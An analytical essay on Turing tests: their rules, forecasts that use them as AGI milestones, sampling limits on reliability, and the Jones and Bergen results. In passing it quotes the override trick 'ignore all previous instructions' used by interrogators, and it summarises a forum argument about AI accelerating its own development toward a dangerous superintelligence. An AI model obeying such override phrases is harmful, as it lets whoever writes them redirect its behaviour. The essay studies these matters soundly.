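# What passing a Turing test says about reliable AI performance at scale

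## The Turing test and what a pass is taken to show

The Turing test judges a machine by its conversation. A person types questions to hidden partners, at least one of them a machine, and tries to tell from the replies which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague to be worth discussing. For most of the next seventy years, no program came close to passing a serious version. That changed with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *RogueAI* (2026), a paper about spotting deceptive chatbots, says these models routinely pass in casual settings, but that few researchers take this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense.

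Harder versions of the test have also served as milestones in forecasts and bets about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human ability. Forecasters and bettors need an event that a stranger can check, and AGI is not one. A pass in a two-hour test with hostile judges more or less meets that need, so they have often used it in place of AGI.

All these tests are interview tests, which are based on a limited number of conversations. A pass means only that the system met the criterion of one particular test, and the criteria vary widely even though the tests are all called Turing tests.

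### Turing's game and Turing's prediction

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, started from a parlour game for three people. A man and a woman, known only as X and Y, sit apart from an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and then has to say which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

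The standard, then, is a comparison between two error rates. If men in this game deceive the interrogator 40% of the time, the machine has to do so at least as often. Turing set no fixed percentage and gave no sample size, though the paper briefly mentions using a number of interrogators and compiling statistics. In a 1952 BBC radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, which would have to judge "quite a number of times" and would sometimes really be dealing with a man.

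In a different part of the 1950 paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a forecast about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion, but people have used it as a pass mark. *Searching for artificial intelligence* (Decoding the Heavens, 2008) gave the rule of that year's Loebner Prize, a long-running Turing-test contest, as fooling 30% of the judges. That rule is lenient, because an interrogator who is right 70% of the time still identifies the machine much more often than chance. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports a test in Finnish, used a stricter standard,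 identification no better than chance, and its model passed.

Turing thought talk could reveal so much because questions and answers can bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". His sample questions call for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. But he also ruled that the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a witness may brag about strength or heroism without having to show any.

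The witness does not have to be right either. Asked to add 34957 to 70764, the imagined witness pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100. Turing did not comment on the slip, but later in the paper he explained that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, since its accuracy would otherwise reveal it as a machine. Steve Worswick, who built the contest chatbot Mitsuku, ran into the same problem in practice. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reproduces a passage in which he observed that a bot that knows the exact population of Norway seems less human than one that has no idea. The game rewards resemblance to a person, errors included, which is a drawback in a test that people want to use as evidence of reliable work.

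### The rules of the milestone tests

The best-known bet on the Turing test is between Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur. Kurzweil bets that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, and Kapor bets against it. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit organisation, administers the wager. Kurzweil remarked that Turing was "very specifically nonspecific" about how to run the test, so *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out a procedure. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total, six of them with the computer. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

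To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must declare it human.
- Each judge also ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking condition is easy to overlook, but it means a computer can fail even when all three judges call it human. Suppose each judge ranks the computer second from the bottom, above the same foil. Its median rank is 2, the foils' medians are 1, 3 and 4, and it fails. Even a perfect imitator would often fail. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition in nine trials out of sixteen, or about 56%.

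A session consists of at least three such trials, each with its own interviews and votes. Kurzweil's general rules do not specify how many trials the computer has to win, and they leave detailed procedures to the committee. They also do not require the judges to know anything about AI. There can be several sessions before the deadline, and Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer passes any one of them.

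Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, hosts a question about a test meant to be tougher, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of communication with the judges. "Informed" means that all the judges, and all the human participants the AI competes against, have an expert understanding of current AI and how it fails. "Adversarial" means that the judges try in good faith to unmask the AI while the human participants try to prove they are human. The AI passes if at least 50% of the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the human participants.

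The test's conditions are severe, but its pass mark is lenient. With five human participants, the AI passes if at least half the judges name one of the humans when asked to identify the impostor. Half of this expert panel can therefore identify the AI correctly, three times the one-in-six rate expected from blind guessing, and the AI still passes. The Kurzweil–Kapor rules, by contrast, would often fail a machine that nobody could tell from a person.

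The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) defined the arrival of AGI as the moment when a system is developed that can pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human who has access to experts. A pass requires at least half the judges to rate the AI more human than at least a third of the human participants.

The Loebner Prize provided another standard. In its 2018 final, four judges each questioned a bot and a human for 25 minutes a round over four rounds, and a bot had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal. The organisers dropped this format after 2018 and ended the contest after 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed as "ambiguous". A much more active forecast, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), still uses the silver standard as one of four requirements a single system must meet.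 The others are a common-sense reading test, the mathematics section of the SAT, and the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge.

That question requires a system "able to reliably pass" a Loebner-silver test. "Reliably" is the only reference to consistency in these milestones, and the criterion doesn't specify a number of attempts or a success rate. Metaculus's stricter question about general AI uses the same word, for a two-hour adversarial test with text, images and audio. But its criteria, as preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, accept "a single demonstration" of a pass if the site's administrators find the test well designed, so a system could fail nine such tests, pass the tenth, and still count as passing reliably.

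### What forecasters take a pass to mean

In October 2025 the Metaculus forecast for the long, informed, adversarial test was 10 May 2029, based on 175 forecasters, with the middle half of the distribution running from November 2026 to October 2033. In the same month 525 forecasters put the chance that an AI completes the Kurzweil–Kapor test before 2030 at 85%, on Barnett's (2020) question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. The first forecast implies a chance between 50% and 75% by the same deadline, so forecasters seem to regard the informed test as harder, despite its lenient pass mark. In July 2025 traders on the prediction market Manifold gave Kurzweil a 60% chance of winning his bet, on *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*

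The estimate on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* moved from September 2032 in mid-March 2026 to 15 April 2030 by early December, more than two years closer in less than nine months.

Dates reveal little about what a pass is taken to show, but one forecasting question addresses this directly. Metaculus's *How many years after the silver Turing Test is passed* (2020) concerns the gap between a Loebner-silver pass and AGI, which forecasters put at 1.3 years in October 2025. Taken at face value, this means they regard a pass as very nearly the last step before AGI. But there were only 41 forecasters, and a short gap has more than one explanation. They may think a pass demonstrates most of what AGI needs, or equally that everything in AI is moving so fast that any two milestones will fall close together. And if by AGI they mean something like Metaculus's own general-AI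 criteria, which include a Turing test, the gap is short partly by definition.

Forecasts differ considerably between AI that passes tests and AI that has large economic effects. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament on catastrophic risks with 169 participants, including 80 "superforecasters", people with a strong record on shorter-run questions. One question was when a single system would "reliably pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test" and also do well at answering questions across many fields, at programming problems and at Montezuma's Revenge. The superforecasters' median answer was 2060, according to the results Rose Hadshar wrote up with the institute. A survey after the tournament used definitions based on economic effects. In it, superforecasters gave a 13% chance by 2070 to AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that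 transforms the world as profoundly, and 3.8% to a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. The experts in the tournament showed the same pattern less sharply, and their corresponding figures were 2046, 25% and 16%.

Most of these answers predate ChatGPT's wide use, so the dates are stale. The survey offered no reward for accuracy and had more respondents than the tournament question, but the difference in forecasts is too large for that to explain. These forecasters thought a machine that could pass the interview was about as likely as not to exist by 2060, but thought machines were unlikely to take over human work even ten years later. There is a smaller gap between the forecasts for Barnett's question and one listed beside it. Metaculus users gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass the Kurzweil–Kapor test by the deadline. On the other question, 65 forecasters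 gave a 13% chance that, by the same deadline, an AI told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform would do so within a few months. Most people would fail that task too, so it doesn't measure ordinary competence, but it does require months of action, while the Turing test requires none.

### From a pass to dependable work

People arguing about what a pass proves often confuse capability with reliability. Capability is what a system can do on at least some attempts under favourable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does what is required across repeated runs, changed conditions and long use. A program that books the right flight on one attempt in three is capable of the task, but too unreliable to do it without a person checking each booking before it takes effect.

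The distinction bites in deployment, the use of a system on real tasks by many people or organisations, often as many simultaneous copies. It bites hardest for transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. (The 15% jump in world output in the tournament survey was an attempt to make that idea measurable.)

With the terms fixed, the reasoning that carries people from an interview to a transformed or endangered world has four steps:

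1. The system passed an interview test.
2. So it converses like a person in general, and not just in the conversations the judges happened to have.
3. So it has general ability, of the kind people use in work as well as in talk.
4. So it can do dependable unsupervised work, with transformative or dangerous effects.

Hardly anyone writes out the whole chain, but people do assert parts of it. Kurzweil's rules go from the first line to the third in one sentence, counting a computer as having demonstrated human-level intelligence if the judges cannot reliably unmask it. A trader in the comments on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* thought it "pretty unlikely" that anything less than true AGI could pass a long, informed, adversarial test, while another dismissed the criteria as irrelevant to AGI. The best support for the first trader's view is the adversarial format. *On the Loebner Silver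 Prize* stresses that a judge who finds one weak point can aim every later question at it, and the judges have hours to find one. This is a serious argument that a machine that passes has general ability, at least of the kind that shows up in text, but it says much less about whether the machine would do a job properly the ten-thousandth time.

The inference from a pass to transformative or dangerous effects has drawn the most open disagreement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people concerned about AI risk, a commenter under *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* objected to using the test as a definition of AGI, arguing that a pass might be neither sufficient nor necessary for such effects. An AI that passes might change little in the economy, because of regulation or cost, and might pose no great danger because it lacks goals of its own or the power to overwhelm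 humanity. Judges might also still be able to tell an AI from a person long after it had become economically transformative or capable of taking over the world. Samotsvety had conceded this second point when it chose the definition.

Defenders of the step on the forum argue that a single system that meets all of Metaculus's varied criteria, including a Turing test, must be general enough to do many other things, such as AI research. They say it would therefore speed up its own development and soon lead to a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, which would be lethal. On this view, a pass is a sign that this danger is near, even if the chatbot that passed is harmless.

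A critic there answered that none of the criteria has anything to do with AI research, and that they don't rule out a system trained specifically for the listed tasks. A developer could tune an existing language model on each task and produce a single network that technically meets the definition but is good at little else. The defender agreed that the wording allows this, but noted that no one seemed to be doing it even though it looked feasible.

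The critic has the better of this exchange, I think most readers would agree, on what the criteria establish.

Automating research would require an AI to run experiments for days and notice when they go wrong, which a judge in a text chat does not observe. When pressed for a better measure, the defender proposed the ability to do AI research as well as the top staff of the leading companies. The critic agreed that people who worry about automated research should forecast it directly. The defender still worried that by the time anyone could tell whether such a forecast was right, the point of no return might already have passed.

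## How much a few conversations can prove

If a machine fools a particular set of judges, concluding that it converses like a person in general means generalizing from a sample, as pollsters and factory inspectors do. The same arithmetic limits what anyone can conclude, however well the machine did in the test.

### What a flawless record rules out

Suppose a system has a failure rate of p, meaning that it fails in a fraction p of its conversations. The tester can define failure in any way that makes each conversation either a success or a failure. If the conversations are drawn independently from the same range of uses, each succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)^n.

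A system with a high failure rate will seldom produce a long clean run. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of p that would produce a run this clean less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For three interviews, the cube root of 0.05 is about 0.37, so the limit is about 63%. A system that fails in 63% of conversations would still get through three without a failure about one time in twenty.

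For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is nearly −p when p is small, so p is roughly 3/n.

| Flawless conversations | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
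| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | one in a million | one in a million |

The limit is a worst case, not a best guess. Someone who started out thinking every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely would, after n clean trials, put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(n + 2). After three interviews that is one in five, which is much lower than 63% but still far too high for unsupervised work. A person with strong prior reasons to trust the system could reasonably expect a much lower rate, but very little of that confidence would come from the interviews.

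The limit on how often a system fails in a two-hour interview stays about the same if we count each exchange as a separate trial. If each interview has 100 exchanges, three interviews make 300 trials, and the limit falls to about 1% per exchange. But a system that fails in 1% of exchanges has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100, which matches the limit we get from counting whole interviews. The per-exchange limit is more useful only if the system will be used for shorter conversations.

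To show a failure rate below one in a million, a tester needs about three million flawless conversations. At two hours each, they would take about 685 years if held one after another. Ten thousand judges working in parallel could finish in 600 hours each, but that is still six million hours of careful judging. If the system fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations, and the tester needs 4.7 million conversations instead of three million.

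Passing the usual tests does not even require a flawless record. Under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, two of the three judges' votes can be enough. If being identified as a machine counts as a failure, a two-to-one result is compatible with a system that such judges would identify 86% of the time.

### A thousand five-minute games

The best-known evidence that machines now pass comes from a much larger sample. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes two experiments with five-minute conversations. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a third with fifteen-minute conversations. The researchers registered their hypotheses for all three experiments in advance.

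Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was the person. The five-minute experiments involved 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They took turns, playing four rounds as interrogator and four as the human witness. The 1,023 usable games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

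Jones and Bergen mainly tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two sets of instructions. The plain instructions told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator it was human, and supplied recent news and some facts that the human participants would know. The "persona" instructions also told it to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had chosen this persona and these two models after trying five prompts and seven models. They also tested GPT-4o with the plain instructions, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

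The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator judged it to be the human. A perfect imitator would score about 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
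| GPT-4o, plain | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 beat real people in almost three out of four games with the persona, but in about one out of three without it. In UC San Diego's press release on the work, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models can appear human but have "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take" to do so.

The fifteen-minute experiment used GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games. With the persona, GPT-5 won 59% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 56%, while ELIZA won 17%. Both models therefore passed, this time in conversations with nearly three times as many messages.

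Both the model and the interview length changed, so the drop from 73% to 59% can't be attributed to the extra time alone. LLaMa-3.1 allows a fairer comparison: among Prolific participants, it fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. This suggests that longer interviews are harder, but with samples of about 140 and 150 games, a drop of that size could easily be chance.

In earlier three-party tests, Jones and Bergen note, interrogators identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In one of those tests, which used GPT-4-Turbo and followed Turing's instructions closely, only one participant mistook the machine for the human. Yet *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2025), by Jones, Bergen and two colleagues, reported that GPT-4 passed as human 54% of the time in an easier format, where the interrogator talks to one witness and has no real person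 alongside for comparison. Actual humans passed 67% of the time. GPT-4o reached 77% in that format when given a persona, but only 21% when given plain instructions and compared with a real person.

A pass applies to a model given a specific prompt and tested in a specific format by specific judges, so it makes little sense to ask whether GPT-4o passes without specifying all three.

### Marcus's and Ord's objections

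When the first version of the study came out, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. He credited the researcher Toby Ord with quickly spotting that the fine print made the result less convincing. Marcus thought the bar was artificially low, and wrote that fooling many people for a few minutes "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours".

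He also thought the persona was a trick. He compared it to that of Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that became famous in 2014 by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for evasive and childish answers. He pointed out that without the persona, ChatGPT had lost to ELIZA.

The last point is a little overstated. GPT-4o trailed ELIZA by about two percentage points, no real difference, and GPT-4.5 with plain instructions scored higher than ELIZA, though not significantly in either group. Still, it is remarkable that a leading model of 2025 did not clearly beat a program from the 1960s until someone told it what sort of person to be. Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs some instructions and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model directly. That seems right as a defence of the claim that the system passed, but it doesn't show how the model behaves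 when it has to work out for itself what a situation calls for.

The fifteen-minute experiment partly answers concerns about the test's length, but nobody in these experiments faced a trained judge for hours, and the interrogators had no reward for getting it right. Jones and Bergen suggest trying tests of an hour or more, expert judges and incentives next. Marcus has since conceded, in Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, that language models "pretty arguably, do pass". He had never thought passing mattered much, because he regards the test as a measure of human gullibility.

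The test also has a statistical weakness, which Jones and Bergen discuss. They count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly *below* 50%, which is easier to achieve with a small sample. If a machine played four games and lost them all, it would pass without fooling anyone. Interrogators who were purely guessing would produce that result 6% of the time, so by the usual 5% standard the machine would not have done significantly worse than chance. The ELIZA games are therefore important, because they show that the experiment was large enough, and the interrogators attentive enough, to detect a machine that was distinguishable from a human. GPT-4.5's score avoids the problem because it was significantly above 50% in both groups.

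### What a win rate measures

A win rate of 73% means that judges took the machine for the human in 73% of games. It does not mean that the machine failed in the other 27%. If it did, a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail half the time, because judges who guess will pick the human in half the games.

Making human-like mistakes helped in these experiments, as it does in Turing's game. In Jones and Bergen's data, interrogators who cited a witness's lack of knowledge were among the most likely to identify the human correctly. One explained that a witness "didn't know something that any AI should know". Bergen says in the UC San Diego release that the models won partly by making the mistakes a person would make.

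Interrogators' expectations can also affect the result. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or fails to fit their idea of an AI. These ideas change, so a machine's win rate could fall next year even if the machine stays the same.

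A much larger project separates human likeness from accuracy more directly. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues ran 72,191 short imitation tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 automated ones. The tests used material from 636 people and 37 AI systems, including picture captions, one-word associations, conversation transcripts and three visual tasks. A judge typically saw one answer or transcript and said whether a person or a machine had produced it.

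The study's "detectability" score is the average of how often judges correctly identified human material and how often they correctly identified machine material. Human judges scored 57% for captions, 53% for word associations and 57% for conversations, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

One captioning system, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on standard measures of caption quality, but BLIP was better at passing for human. Human judges also missed differences that a simple statistical classifier detected. Without looking at the pictures, the classifier correctly labelled 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine ones, compared with 67% and 46% for the judges.

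### More conversations of the same kind

A bigger test would give a more precise estimate of the win rate. GPT-4.5 with the persona won 185 of 254 games, which puts its underlying win rate between about 67% and 78%, with 95% confidence. A hundred times as many games would shrink that range to about one percentage point.

The narrower range would still apply only to five-minute chats with people like these, mostly on topics they chose. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, asked about opinions, feelings or experiences in half, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. We would learn almost nothing about how the model handles a contract from another 25,000 conversations about weekend plans.

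Even modest changes to a test can move the result further than sampling error would. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona won 65% of its games against Prolific participants and 45% against undergraduates, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The undergraduates may have done better because they shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about lunch spots. A million games with Prolific participants alone would have given an extremely precise win rate that was still about twenty points too high for undergraduates.

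After tens of thousands of tests in which judges could barely tell machines from people, Zhang and colleagues built a phone app that let judges put their own questions to a person and to GPT-3.5. A model from the same family had imitated people fairly well in the transcripts. The judges using the app identified the machine every time, even when the researchers told the human witnesses to imitate a machine.

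The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking questions, because several things changed at once. The judges now chose the topics. GPT-3.5 sometimes responded to a sensitive question with a refusal that identified it as an AI, and the timing and length of its replies may have revealed this too. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) come closer to isolating the effect. They gave people transcripts of Turing tests and found that these readers were less accurate than the interrogators who had held the conversations, and worse than chance overall.

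The same point holds for failure rates. Suppose that 90% of a system's uses in deployment resemble its test conversations and 10% are of some other kind. With enough flawless trials, testers could push the upper limit on the failure rate for the first group as close to zero as they liked, but the system might still fail in every one of the remaining uses. Unless testers have some other reason to think the two groups are alike, they can't put the upper limit on the overall failure rate below 10%, however many test conversations they hold.

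### What a hostile expert adds

The arithmetic so far treats test conversations as random draws, but judges in a serious Turing test deliberately look for weaknesses. This is the best objection to the sampling argument, and it is correct within limits.

A few interviews by an expert can be more likely to find a rare weakness than a million ordinary conversations. If ordinary users would run into a weakness once in a million conversations, a tester who samples ordinary use needs about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding it. An expert who knows what sort of question tends to expose such weaknesses might have a 50% chance of finding it in any given interview. Five independent interviews of that kind would have about a 97% chance of finding it.

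If each interview has a chance d of exposing an existing weakness, the chance that n interviews all miss it is (1 − d)^n. This is the earlier formula with the expert's skill in place of the failure rate. Bringing the chance that they all miss the weakness below 5% takes 29 interviews if d is 10% and 299 if d is 1%.

Some evidence suggests that hostile questioning works. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or something else bizarre, or used well-known tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few of them tried this, and those who did may simply have been better judges. The evidence on expertise is mixed. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who recognised machine-written material more often than other judges did but were no better at recognising human material. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, people who said they knew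 more about language models were not consistently more accurate, but the researchers had not set out to recruit experts.

Nobody knows d. It depends on which weaknesses the experts have thought of, and three experts who have read the same papers will probably try the same tricks, so their interviews are closer to one trial than to three. The value of d can also drop sharply for reasons unrelated to a system's ability. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their live test with a different model, LLaMA-3-70B, and switched off its safeguards, the judges were no longer always right. They did improve as the conversations went on, which supports Marcus's demand for longer tests.

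An adversarial interview also doesn't show how often a system fails. A weakness the expert finds is real even if random trials never trigger it, but the interview doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter it. If the expert finds nothing, the system probably lacks the weaknesses that this expert could have found, but the rate at which it fails for other reasons is still unknown.

What the expert is looking for matters just as much. A judge in a Turing test looks for signs that the witness is a machine. Some of these are also signs of bad work, such as losing track of the conversation or contradicting itself. But a judge might identify a system as a machine because it multiplied two large numbers instantly and correctly, and might let a plausible wrong answer about drug dosages pass because a person could have made the same mistake. For errors like the wrong dosage, d may be close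 to zero, however hostile the judge.

Some failures have no trigger for an expert to find. A system might miscopy one figure in 10,000 at random, whatever the figure and whoever is asking. To show that the error rate is below one in 10,000, an expert needs as many error-free copies as anyone else, about 30,000.

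## Whether fluent conversation is evidence of other abilities

A machine could in principle converse exactly like a person and be useless for anything else. If that could easily happen in practice, passing a Turing test would matter little, because chat alone won't transform an economy. A pass is a milestone only if a system needs many other abilities to converse like a person. Turing seems to have thought it does. As Rapaport points out in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026), Turing compared his game to the viva voce, the spoken examination that shows whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

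### Dennett's quick probe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this idea a name. Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, an essay first published in 1985, called it the "quick-probe assumption": nothing could win Turing's game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. Spelled out, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. A judge may raise any subject, and the machine can't know in advance which.
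2. Sensible replies require knowledge of the world and reasoning about it, as well as knowledge of language.
3. No machine of feasible size could store a suitable reply to everything a judge might say.
4. So a machine that keeps replying sensibly must have broad knowledge and an ability to reason.
5. That knowledge and ability would also serve it in many tasks other than conversation.

The first premise depends on the judge. Dennett later distinguished "friendly conversation" from "aggressive probing", and most of the interviews in Jones and Bergen's experiments were friendly. In *Turing Tests*, a post to an AI mailing list, Firschein (1986) summarised Dennett's view that the unrestricted test is "plenty strong if well used", but that weakened versions are everywhere.

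Dennett had seen how a few good answers can mislead. CYRUS, a program by the computer scientist Janet Kolodner, answered typed questions as if it were the American secretary of state Cyrus Vance. It could work out that Vance's wife had met the wife of Israel's prime minister. But when Dennett asked whether Vance had ever met a female head of state, the program could not answer yes or no. Anyone who heard a person work out the fact about the wives would assume that the person could also answer Dennett's question.

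Dennett explained the logic of a quick probe with a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain elaborate French fish dish for lunch. None of these things makes a city great, but a city that has them all almost certainly has much else. The test stops working once a town sets out to pass it. He said that Great Falls, Montana, could pass by hiring some musicians, some basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

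How a machine comes to pass a Turing test therefore matters as much as whether it passes. *The flawed Turing test* compares the test to a school inspection, whose findings mean much less if the school has been preparing its pupils for the visit. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that Turing meant to exclude such cases, and that a machine qualifies for his test only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. On that reading, it is unclear whether GPT-4.5 qualifies, because OpenAI did not build it for the Turing test but it needed the persona Jones and Bergen gave it to pass.

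French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, concluded that no computer could pass a rigorous Turing test unless it had experienced the world as humans do. A judge can ask questions that draw on associations people build up over a lifetime, such as how well an invented word would work as the name of a breakfast cereal. If French is right, the test's most searching questions detect whether a machine has experienced the world this way, which an employer has no particular reason to care about.

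The fifth premise is the weakest, at least when applied to work. A machine that can explain how to reconcile a company's accounts probably knows a good deal about accounting. But it may still lose its place halfway through reconciling the accounts of four hundred companies, and the judge can't ask for a demonstration under Turing's rules. How closely skill in conversation correlates with skill at work is an empirical question, and Dennett offered examples rather than measurements. stevereads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), a blog review of a collection of his essays, criticizes the collection for containing surprisingly few scientific results.

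### Block's table of answers

The third premise, about storage, deals with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of different conversations that fit into an hour is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a very large, well-funded team listing every one in which the second speaker's contributions make sense, perhaps by writing whatever his Aunt Bertha would have said.

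The machine stores the list of conversations. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin A, B, C, and so on for the whole hour. It responds sensibly to anything, but in Block's view it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

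Block used the machine to argue that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. Philosophers have disputed this. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, for instance, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings.

For dependable work, whether the machine's list is complete matters more than whether the machine is intelligent. With a complete list, it would do clerical work very well, at least for an hour at a time and on tasks Aunt Bertha could do. An incomplete list is more worrying because the machine would do well on inputs the programmers had covered and fail without warning on all others.

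A complete list of conversations would be impossible to build in practice. Block cites an estimate of 10^30 grammatical twenty-word sentences and supposes that 10^15 of them are meaningful. At a hundred sentences an hour, that gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a fair philosophical reply, but it doesn't weaken the case for using the quick probe as a practical guide.

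He also suggests a more practical machine. People in a long Turing test get bored, misread questions and ramble, so a machine need not be perfect to match them. It could combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA searched the user's message for key words such as "father", turned "you" into "I", and saved a remark containing "my" to use later when it had no other reply. Nobody knows how well a better set of tricks would do, and the size of the complete list doesn't help answer that.

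### Shieber's reply

Shieber (2007) argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* that a fairly short test can rule out the complete list using behaviour alone. He models the test on the interactive proof, a computer science procedure in which one party asks another random questions and becomes convinced of something with a small, known chance of error.

The first part goes from a sample to a general capacity. Shieber counts a system as having the capacity if it would respond sensibly to more than half of all possible sequences of remarks, including those that no one will ever type. A judge draws k sequences at random, and the system responds sensibly to more than 75% of them. If its true share were below half, the chance of so good a score would be less than

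e^(−k/16).

The formula gives about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences, about 1 in 140 million for 300, and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Shieber's figure for 300 is 1 in 10^10. The formula isn't useful for three interviews, but the chances can be calculated directly. A system that responds sensibly in exactly half of all conversations has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three, and an even chance of doing so in at least two.

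The second part of the argument is that a machine that only looks up replies would need too much storage. English carries about one bit of information per character, so every extra character roughly doubles the number of possible conversations, and the machine needs space for at least half of them. Shieber estimates that the universe could hold at most 10^200 bits. There are more possible conversations than that at a length of about 670 characters, which is around 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a conversation of under five minutes would exceed the limit.

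Real computers run out of storage much sooner. A terabyte is about 8 × 10^12 bits, and there are already more conversations than that at a length of 43 characters, or about nine words. A language model of that size that talks sensibly with anyone can't simply be reciting stored conversations. It must have learned something that applies to conversations it has never seen, and to this extent the quick probe works.

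Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument against the test succeeds. His result is also little evidence of how consistently a system uses its capacity. A threshold of one half is very low for work. He notes that one could choose 80% instead, but a threshold close to 100% needs far more conversations, and showing a failure rate of one in a million again requires the three million flawless conversations. The share of sensible responses doesn't measure accuracy, because a sensible response can be wrong. It also doesn't distinguish a system that always handles half of the questions from one that handles every question half of the time. This matters in practice because a list of questions to avoid is enough to use the first system, while someone has to check every response from the second.

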